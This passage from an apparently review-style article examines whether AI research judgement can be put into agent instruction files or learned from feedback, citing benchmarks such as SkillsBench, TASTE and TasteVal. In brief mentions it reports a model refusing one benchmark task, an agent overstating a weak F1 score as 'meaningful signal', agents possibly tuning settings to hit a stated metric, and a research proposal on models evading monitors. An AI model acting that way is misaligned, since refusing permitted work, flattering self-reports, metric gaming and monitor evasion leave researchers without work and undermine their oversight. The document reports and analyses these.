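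Software engineering shows a similar pattern. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) describes SWE-Skills-Bench, in which agents attempted about 565 tasks from real software projects with and without 49 public instruction files. Hong and colleagues report that many of the files helped little, and some did harm because their advice conflicted with how the project worked. A general file on activation patching could do the same harm in a lab with its own conventions for storing activations.

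In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, looked at why files help in some cases and not in others. For 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single file, they compared that file with public ones, which they chose by relevance from about 37,600:

| Model and harness | No file | Benchmark's file | Most relevant public file |
|---|---|---|---|
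| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

Relevance was a poor guide to how useful a file would be. One task gave agents laboratory results in mixed units, and the best-matching public file was a medical unit converter. The converter required the unit of each value as input, but the hard part of the task was inferring the units from what is physiologically plausible. A lower-ranked file included the reference ranges needed for that inference. The TransformerLens file has a similar weakness, since it has code for patching one prompt into another but little help with choosing the prompts.

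Cheng and colleagues also ran all 87 tasks on nine combinations of three models and three harnesses. The files raised the average score for every combination, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 tasks (37%), the files helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each combination attempted each task only three times under each condition, so one lucky run can look like a gain.

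At least one case seems to be more than luck. In a task on scheduling exams, the files recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek in Codex solved the task in all three attempts without the files and ran out of time in all three with them. In one of the attempts with the files, it set up the problem incorrectly, corrected it, and then kept debugging until time ran out. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same files. In one run its exact method also failed, so it switched to an approximate one that the task allowed.

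GPT-5.5 succeeded in that run because it stopped following the recommendation. Cheng and colleagues report that agents skip and adapt instructions, but they do not count how often or say which steps agents skip most. Such a count would be hard to interpret, since skipping a step may be a lapse or good judgement. Agents do now open the files more often, in 90–99% of runs for recent leading models compared with about half for older set-ups, according to the June announcement.

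The exam case also suggests that some scores are too favourable. BenchFlow (2026), which runs SkillsBench, excludes attempts that ran out of time from its official scores, so it could miss this kind of harm. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, Li and colleagues found a gain of 19.7 points, whereas Cheng and colleagues found 11.9 with the same number of tasks. The treatment of timeouts is one possible reason for the difference, but other settings may have differed too.

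Cheng and colleagues used their comparisons to draw up 17 recommendations for authors. Several would suit an interpretability file, such as saying where a method does not apply, what must change before another attempt, and when to switch methods. Another is to keep a justified standard during repairs unless there is evidence that it is wrong, which would have been useful to the Goodfire agent that called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". The recommendations come from reading individual cases, though, and nobody has yet added them to files one at a time to see which work.

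### A library of scientific method

Some authors have tried to write down scientific judgement as well as software commands. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 files that their company, K-Dense, maintains for fields from genomics to medical imaging. They begin by observing that an agent asked to analyse an experiment will usually return working code, but the analysis may still be indefensible. For example, the agent may count 100 cells from each of three mice as 300 independent samples, when the sample size is three because the treatment was given to mice.

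The library's rule for this case is to count the units that received the treatment. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake by treating 10,000 tokens from 20 documents as 10,000 independent observations. A reviewer would call this a failure of judgement, but a one-sentence rule can prevent it. Quite a lot of what looks like judgement may be avoiding mistakes that are common enough to have names.

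However, an agent has to realise that it needs the rule. The complete library has almost three million tokens of text, far more than a model can usefully read at once, so the agent sees only a short description of each file, with a median length of 67 tokens, until it opens one. Kassis and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions are to each other, but not how often an agent picks the right file. Their first rule for users is to name the files they want, which leaves the choice to someone who already knows what the analysis requires.

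Kassis and colleagues say they have not shown that the library improves an agent's scientific work. A language model usually drafted their own files, and the team then reviewed the text and tried out the workflows where it could. They call this maintenance rather than validation. K-Dense has benchmarks for several files, and it supplied files for some of the science tasks in the revised SkillsBench, where science gained more than any other field. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how the other files perform. Kassis and colleagues expect the files on method and judgement to be the hardest to evaluate, because the help they offer is least like looking something up.

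A proper test would keep the agent and tasks the same, change only the instruction files, and grade the answers against published standards instead of the files' own text. The tasks would also have to be hard, because if the agent already gets nearly everything right without the files, a good file and a useless one will get similar scores.

### Recording more than a manual holds

People who write instructions tend to describe a job in general terms and leave out decisions they no longer notice making. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering those decisions. One well-known version is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described in 1989. An interviewer asks an expert about one difficult past incident, and they go through it several times. They first establish what happened, then find the points where the expert could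 have acted differently. The interviewer then asks questions about each point, such as what the expert noticed, what they expected to see, and what a beginner would have done.

Klein's best-known example is a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house moments before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant attributed his decision to a sixth sense. In the interview, he recalled that the fire had not responded to water as a kitchen fire should, and that the living room was too hot and too quiet. The main fire was in the basement, under the floor where the crew had been standing. Anyone can now write down those cues as a warning sign, but the lieutenant could not have supplied them if asked for his rules.

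The same questions would suit interpretability. A researcher asked for advice on SAE features will probably say something like "check that the feature is real". An interviewer could instead ask about the last feature they believed in for a week and then dropped, what first made them suspicious, and which plot they looked at next. The answers would be specific enough to put in a file, but they would be reconstructions, and people remember their reasoning as tidier than it was. Each interview also takes an expert's time and covers only a few decisions. None of the studies above tested instruction files written from such interviews.

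Laboratory notebooks avoid the problem of memory because scientists write them during the work. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns notebooks into instruction files and concentrates on preserving how sure the scientist was, which is usually lost in the process. A careless summary could turn the remark "I am not sure the second read is reliable" into an instruction to discard the second reading, a mistake Liu and colleagues call "uncertainty laundering". The opposite mistake is to treat a firm instruction, such as to cut off an invalid part of a recording, as just another opinion.

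In their system, a language model first picks out the remarks that should affect later work and labels each one as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion. A "fact" here is only something the author stated without hedging. An ordinary program then copies each remark into the file with its label and original wording, so no model can rephrase it. By default, a judgement leads the agent to keep data and flag them for review, and a suggestion is only advice. Even when a remark is labelled a fact, the agent may take a drastic step such as deleting data only if the recording itself supports it.

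Liu and colleagues tested the files on 48 recordings from three laboratory sessions, where an agent had to decide whether to keep, flag, cut or discard each one. Of seven set-ups, only theirs avoided both mistakes. The labels can't be the only reason, because some of the set-ups that failed also showed them to the agent. The successful one added cautious instructions and a program that checked each decision against the signal. Three sessions is also a very small sample. The first step is still unreliable, since the best model answered all three questions correctly (whether a remark matters, what type it is and how sure the author was) for only 52% of passages.

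Interpretability teams could apply the same idea to their chat logs and experiment notes. A note such as "Feature 412 might be sarcasm, only looked at ten examples" should not become "feature 412 detects sarcasm" in a file that a hundred agents will read. But a notebook contains only what its author wrote down, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never recorded.

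### When the instructions go out of date

An accurate file can also be out of date a year later. Orchestra Research's *SAELens*, an instruction file for training and using SAEs, now includes notes on version 6 of the software, which removed several old settings and changed what one of the main commands returns. Problems like this are usually easy to find, because outdated code often stops with an error and the agent can look up the new command.

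Outdated beliefs in an instruction file don't produce an error message. The SAELens file begins its explanation by stating that individual neurons respond to several distinct kinds of context, and it presents SAEs as the solution. This was the standard view for years. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A month later, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

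These results make it reasonable to look at the neurons first, which takes far less work than training an SAE. They don't show that SAEs are useless, and a neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once could still contribute different ones on different occasions. An agent that treats the file's opening as settled has no reason to look at the neurons first. It will train the SAE and report its features, and nothing in the output will show that a simpler method might have worked.

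The file also sets a standard for good work. Its targets include 50 to 200 active features per token and fewer than 5% of features never activating. Its training checklist ends with these statistics and has no step for reading the features themselves. Olah and Jermyn had warned in 2024 that such figures can look very promising but mislead, so the file left out advice that some in the field had already given.

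Authors often don't update their files. Of the 238 files that Hong and colleagues collected, 96 had never changed after their first version. Among the rest, faults rarely disappeared, although many of the files were less than a year old. Hong and colleagues found content that would go out of date in only 3% of files, but they counted only information that depends on knowing the current date. Their definition leaves out statements about how neurons work, which can also become outdated.

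The labels from Notes2Skills could help here if writers added a date and a reason to each one. An agent could then check an entry such as "Neurons mix unrelated concepts (judgement, 2023, from inspecting small models)" against newer work. Somebody still has to decide when a new result is strong enough to change the file, and researchers have not yet agreed on the dispute over neurons.

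## Can research taste be put into words?

Most of these files help an agent do work that someone else has already chosen. A file on research taste would have to help the agent choose, for instance between two studies when it has time for only one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran the most direct test so far of whether a written guide can do this. They asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals, then measured how well language models predicted the researchers' choices with and without the guide the researchers had used.

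### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. Filtering left 45 questions with three proposals each. One proposal would test whether an AI model can evade a monitoring system more easily if it has noticed side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

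The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, working alone for about six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The pairs did not discuss these proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could use one pair to check the other.

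Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, the overall figure was 49%. But where a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, though the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' first scores gave only 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something that was not in the scores.

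For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Researchers in the other discussion pair favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the estimate of expert accuracy. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and most of the others did no better than chance.

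The 17-point gap is less reliable than it looks. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Unlike the models, the researchers had discussed the proposals. One researcher supplied about 40% of the verdicts, and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those four proposals, the experts' accuracy falls to about 70%, and Fable 5's is 62%.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to propose and rank small follow-up experiments to seven recent papers on language processing. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, and a panel of three language models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. A model's top choice matched the panel's favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that it was better than the first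 experiment the model had written down. The models could produce good options, but there was little evidence that they could pick the best one. The study also measured taste by the standard of other models, not of human researchers.

### What the rubric added

Baig and colleagues tried giving the models different kinds of help. Some runs included the rubric, which is the scoring guide the researchers had used. Others included examples of the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on other proposals, and others had both. The figures are percentages of the 92 pairs:

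| Model | No help | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Average of all 19 models | 47 | 52 | 54 | 55 |

Fable 5 gained 14 points from the rubric, or about 13 of the 92 pairs. It needed to reason at length to benefit, and scored only 48% when it had the rubric but did little reasoning. On average, though, the rubric lifted the models from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Kimi K3 with both kinds of help scored higher than the headline figure of 60%, which Fable 5 reached with the rubric.

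Changing the request could matter as much as changing the rubric. In the main test, models predicted a particular researcher's choice. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own preference instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. Some of these changes are probably noise.

The rubric is also a poor example of taste put into words. It defines a score of 5 as an idea worthy of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher, and a 3 as one that would not seem out of place if a junior research scholar pitched it over lunch. It advises raters to consider "what good work in that sub-area would look like". Experienced researchers know what this means, and the text helps them put their scores on a common scale, but a reader without that experience learns very little from it. This is Ryle's problem again, because following the instruction to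 judge well requires the ability to judge well. The small average gain therefore doesn't show that a fuller account of taste would fail.

Some lines in the rubric are more specific. Raters should not penalise a proposal for choosing the wrong dataset, because that is easy to change later. They should also ignore how well a proposal answers its question and judge only the research idea. The models often did not follow this last instruction. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Fable 5 got only 31% of these pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, five models, including Fable 5, improved by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, but the result suggests that, when setting up an agent, leaving out distracting information may work better than telling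 the agent to disregard it.

The examples had a different problem, which was that models often turned them into crude rules about individual researchers. In one explanation, a model reasoned that a researcher gives low scores to ideas that rely on synthetic data and high scores only to security tests on real software. Baig and colleagues regard this as overfitting, meaning that the model picked up incidental details of the examples instead of the general judgement behind them. The prompt had asked the model to predict that researcher's choice, so the researcher's habits were relevant, but they would be much less useful to an agent deciding what to work on.

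In a further analysis, Baig and colleagues did find something that could go into a file. They asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and, separately, which was more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly, or even negatively, with their own. So the models could recognise novelty well enough but gave it little weight. A short instruction to give novelty more weight might improve their predictions. Nobody has tested it on new proposals, and the rubric mentions novelty only in a note about penalising repeats of published work.

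Background information on a field seems to help agents less than one might hope. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature up to 2025 in four areas of computer science and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers about 18% as well as the papers matched each other. Some agents had only a definition of the area, while others had a map of its most common tasks and methods, with the share of recent papers on each. The map had much more effect on the variety of the proposals than on how closely they matched later research.

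Although an agent could have good taste and still disagree with most researchers, experts who reviewed a sample without knowing who had written each proposal gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper. The agents usually found the problems that researchers cared about but fell short on the concrete approach.

### Whose taste?

The initial agreement of 53% suggests that there may be no single taste to write down. If one researcher's preferences barely predict another's, even a perfect description of the first researcher's taste would hardly help predict the second's.

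The recorded discussions show that only some of the disagreement was about taste. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
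| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far to consider the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing the literature. Spending more than six minutes on each proposal would remove many of these. Disagreements about facts are more interesting, because much of what people call taste may be beliefs about which methods tend to work. An author could write these beliefs down, and later experiments could test them. Only about a fifth of the disagreements, those where people weighed considerations differently, clearly came from people wanting different things from research. Even there, each researcher could state their own weights, though a laboratory would have to decide whose to use.

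Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to separate shared taste from personal taste. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and the task was to predict their choices on ten more. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. Fan and colleagues first score every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, generality and depth, and then predict a preference for proposal A over B when this sum is positive:

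*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ + adjustments

Each *x* is the difference between A and B on one criterion, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The adjustments come from rules that apply only to certain kinds of proposal. The method first learns general weights and rules from the judgments of language models that have access to the research outcomes, then adapts them to each researcher.

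A prediction counts as correct only if it stays the same when the proposals swap places, so guessing afresh each time would score about 0.25. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the results were:

| What the model had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| The researcher's 15 choices | 0.479 |
| A written profile based on those choices | 0.481 |
| General weights and rules, not adapted to anyone | 0.680 |
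| Weights and rules adapted to the researcher | 0.693 |

The general version did nearly as well as the personal one, which suggests that the researchers' tastes overlapped a good deal despite their conflicts. With only 70 choices to predict, a difference of 0.013 is too small to show whether the personal rules helped. The written profile appeared to be useless to GPT-5.5 but of some use to Claude Opus 5, which scored 0.634 with a written profile and 0.664 with the full method. A description of someone's taste can therefore help one model and not another.

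### Files made from experts' public work

A laboratory could avoid the problem of differing tastes by choosing one researcher whose judgement it trusts. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a tool that tries to write an instruction file based on such a person, developed by K-Dense, the company behind the library of 163 scientific files. Given a name, the tool collects the person's essays, talks, interviews and papers, groups recurring ideas, checks quotations against the sources and writes a SKILL.md or AGENTS.md file. The file on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy begins with the principle of building things from scratch to understand them.

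Kassis distinguishes three things such a file might do: give the agent facts about the expert's views, make it sound like the expert, or make it decide as the expert would. He counts taste as part of the third, and describes it as choosing among the moves a capable model already knows.

The first worked. On 20 questions about obscure positions taken by four experts, an agent with the file answered all 20, while agents working from memory answered at most ten. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the files. A plain keyword search over that material answered 15 to 17, and the test was too small to show whether the file was better than the search. The sources did matter for avoiding false attributions. When a model wrote the expert's profile from memory, the agent attributed a wrong position to the expert on three or four of the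 20 questions, which did not happen with the sourced file or with no profile.

Kassis could not measure the transfer of judgement. In one test, agents looked for problems that he had planted in engineering tasks, and in another they applied an expert's principles to 16 new situations. Agents scored between 94% and 100% in every condition, even without a file, so there was almost no room for a file to help. This may be because many other people give the same advice that an expert gives in public, so a model has probably absorbed it already. A useful test would need cases where the expert would choose differently from the model, which Kassis proposes as the next step.

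He also asked four language models which answers sounded more like the expert. Two preferred answers based on a stereotype of the expert, and the other two showed no preference. Without an answer key, the result depended on which model he asked.

Even a well-sourced file may distort what its subject thinks. Kassis warns that summarising can preserve a view the person has since given up, or turn a conditional remark into a general rule, as with careless summaries of laboratory notes.

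### Measuring what stated criteria miss

In all these tests the words could simply have been badly chosen. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, looked for the limit of what any list of criteria could capture. They collected 2.8 million texts along with the judgements that people had made of them in the ordinary course of things, such as accepting a paper, awarding it a prize or voting for a joke. From these they made 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, and for each task they built three models:

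- **Programs only.** Code computes properties of the text, such as its length or whether a software change passes its tests.
- **Programs and stated criteria.** A language model also scores the text on criteria in plain words, such as whether a paper compares its method with appropriate alternatives.
- **Full training.** A model learns directly from the texts and the judgements, with the scores on the criteria as an extra input.

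The criteria came from existing rubrics, professional guides, and language models' comparisons of successful and unsuccessful texts. Spangher and colleagues also tried to remove clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story.

They measure each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they subtract that first:

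stated share = (*C* − 0.5) / (*F* − 0.5)

Programs and stated criteria predicted votes on short stories with an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.792 for full training. Chance is 0.5, so the programs and criteria achieved 0.165 of full training's 0.292 improvement over chance, or about 57%. The other 43% is the articulability gap, the part of a shared preference that a trained model can predict but stated criteria cannot.

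| Judgement | Stated share |
|---|---|
| Editors' lists of the best stories | 100% |
| Votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for research papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of research papers | 61% |
| Citations of research papers | 58% |
| Votes on short stories | 57% |

In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, stated criteria recovered at least 85% of what was predictable about judgements across the field as a whole, although the gap reached 28% on some coding tasks and 26% on some mathematics tasks. Research papers and fiction had the largest gaps, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to write down research taste, but stated criteria still recovered around three-fifths of what was predictable about the judgement of papers. A file that recovered as much for interpretability would be well worth having.

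More criteria of the same kind would not have closed the gap. On the short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, just below the estimated limit of 0.668. Rewording the criteria and using stronger judges made little difference.

Two people then read texts that scored well under the trained model but not under the criteria, and said these had clear writing, a surprising turn and novelty in common. They often found it hard to describe these qualities further. Novelty may be a special case, since the word is clear enough and the hard part is knowing what already exists. A judge that reads only one paper cannot tell whether others have already made the same point, but a model trained on thousands of papers may have a rough idea. Spangher and colleagues count this familiarity with existing work as part of what people learn by joining a field. An agent that can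 search the literature might find this one of the easier parts of the gap to close.

The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Selections by editors and juries were the easiest to put into words, and popular votes were the hardest. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. The pattern could also arise simply because votes and citations partly reflect attention, which spreads for reasons nobody would list as criteria of quality. Either way, it should be easier to describe what one group of supervisors wants from a project than what makes a paper widely cited.

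Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. It is what remained after they ruled out the other explanations they could test. Its size also depends on the models, since a better judge would shrink it and a better trained model could widen it. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a researcher who went through past decisions with a skilled interviewer might have come up with criteria that the automatic search missed.

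### When the criteria become the target

An incomplete list of criteria can do more harm when an agent works towards it than when a person consults it. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Spangher and colleagues looked for this effect in two ways.

They first compared the criteria model with the fully trained model on human work. When the two disagreed about which paper was most likely to be highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model. The ratio was 2.1 for acceptance decisions and 1.4 for answers to mathematics questions.

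Language models then wrote many responses to the same prompt, and the trained model and the criteria model each ranked them. The trained model's top-ranked response came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's came only at about the 60th percentile of the trained model's. Selecting by the criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than selecting by the trained model lost of the stated criteria.

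One prompt was for a story about a necromancer. The criteria model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, which had top marks for rising tension and payoff and zero for voice. The trained model chose a quiet first-person account with the opposite marks. Each model ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22.

This evidence is weaker than the comparison on human work. The trained model receives the criteria scores as an input, so the stories it ranks highest would tend to do well on them anyway. Nobody asked human readers which of the new stories were better, and Spangher and colleagues left the decisive experiment, training a model to satisfy the criteria, to future work.

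The SAELens file sets a limit on features that never activate. A researcher who looks at the features will treat this limit as a rough sign of health, but an agent that has to meet it can adjust the settings until it does, and may end up with less meaningful features than before. Similarly, if an agent generates a thousand research proposals and keeps the ten that score highest against a written standard, it could select proposals that fit the standard's wording but that a good researcher wouldn't want to run.

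Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap for each task before relying on written criteria, and leaving people in charge where the gap is large and training cannot close it. Nobody has measured it for interpretability. Measuring it would require a large record of which experiments researchers chose, which they rejected and which results they believed, and laboratories rarely keep such records.

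## Can agents acquire research judgement without being told it?

Researchers mostly learn judgement through feedback rather than from a text. The newcomer learns to spot suspicious plots by hearing a supervisor's verdicts, and Nanda tells beginners to guess what their mentor will say and then compare. In both cases, the learner guesses, finds out whether the guess was right and adjusts, without anyone having to state a rule. Neural networks learn in a similar way, so a model might acquire judgement that nobody can write down. It would need feedback, which could come from experimental results or records of what other researchers approved.

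### Models and experts with the same budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments for a problem they are given. It splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words and reads a report of the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model with good judgement can do well even if it programs badly.

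The eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can train on them. Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI processor, within 120 hours overall. The comparison group was 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked with the same Coder under the same limits. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

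The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reaches the same score in 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ends below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model took 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the runs with a geometric mean, so a 2 and a 0.5 average to 1.

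Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), whereas GPT-4, from 2023, reached 0.03. The interval is wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. The figure is also partly indirect, because a model gets no extra credit for beating the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result into expert units. Still, Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the best expert, and it cost an average of $282 per attempt, versus $9,123 for an expert.

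The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, ignoring how much computing it took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. So the recent jump is mostly in how soon models reach a good result. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this jump may be a by-product of general progress, because laboratories may not yet train models directly for this kind of judgement.

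TasteVal measures how well a researcher decides which known idea to try next, which is a large part of everyday research but not all of it. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the submissions with the literature, and it found none with a component that was new to the field. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed the structure of a known method.

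The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Each of the experts' two habits would fit on one line of an instruction file, but the model had not learned them from training on results. That training had given it a good sense of what to try, which is much harder to describe.

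More thinking time seemed to bring out some good habits. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It often made numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would stop early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as in the normal set-up, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the difference could be due to chance.

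### Taking the score away

The Researcher can check its score on every TasteVal task as often as its budget allows, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. According to Nanda's list, people also learn a skill quickly when they soon find out whether they were right, but feedback on research ideas takes months.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models depended on the score by withholding it on four of the tasks. The models knew that someone would score their submissions but not how, and they had no examples to test on. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had access to their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who didn't.

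Both models responded to the missing score by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good substitute score is close to what interpretability researchers do when they choose a metric, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, did it better. This is the study's most encouraging result for interpretability, though it comes from only two models.

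### Learning from other people's verdicts

Where experiments give no quick score, a model could learn from records of what researchers valued, such as citations. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model read the titles and abstracts in each pair, reasoned about them, and was rewarded for picking the more cited paper.

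A medium-sized open model improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted only if the model gave it with the two papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics and mathematics, and the full version got better at predicting reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference. However, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any of this training, so a strong general model can already predict citations nearly as well.

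In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used editors' decisions instead. They reduced recent articles to short pitches that gave the research question and theory but no methods, results or names. The model had to predict which of four journal tiers each article came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the accuracy of the best trained model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

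In management research, a panel of 48 journal editors and board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, not counting ties, while a small model trained on a few thousand examples reached 59.2%. Eleven leading general models averaged 31.1%, even though their prompt contained criteria drawn from experts. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier. Stated criteria barely helped here compared with training on examples.

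The comparison with editors favours the model, because it had trained on 4,479 pitches in the same format, while each editor judged only eight. The model may also have learned to judge pitches partly by their wording. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches, one small model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

A third team, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), used benchmark scores rather than opinions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, small models learned to predict which of two methods scored higher on a benchmark, given the research goal. The team trained them on 10,619 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and tested them on another 869.

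| Record the model learned from | General model, no special training | Trained on verdicts alone | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) | – | 82.7% |
| Journal tier, management | 38.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 59.2% | 40.3% |
| Benchmark results | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% | 71.4% |

Models trained to give only a verdict did better than models trained to explain it first in both studies that compared them. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that the judgement is tacit, and describe their result as Collins's collective tacit knowledge in a form a computer can use. The training methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting reasons into words. But the result fits the finding that stated criteria miss part of what a fully trained model can predict about which papers people will cite.

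### Popular or good?

Citations and journal tiers may be the wrong things to learn. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that such measures reflect author visibility, journal prestige and professional networks more than quality. Tong and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their model never sees authors' names and still improved by 8 to 12 points on sets of pairs that shared an author or a topic. But a title and abstract are enough to show whether a subject is fashionable. Gong and colleagues criticise citations on similar grounds and prefer editors' decisions, which are made before a paper has had time to become well known. They concede that editors may favour incremental work and the dominant approach, and that a model trained on their decisions would inherit this bias.

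Interpretability offers an example of this danger. Sparse autoencoders were central to the field for years. A model that learned from the citations of that period would probably rate another sparse autoencoder proposal highly and give little credit to a proposal to study single neurons, an approach that results from late 2026 have made attractive again. It would have learned what researchers valued at the time, including views they were about to revise.

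Gong and colleagues measured this kind of ageing. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the newest articles, while one trained on recent data scored 58.3%. The first model also predicted the top tier about 50% more often than it should have, because journals have become more selective.

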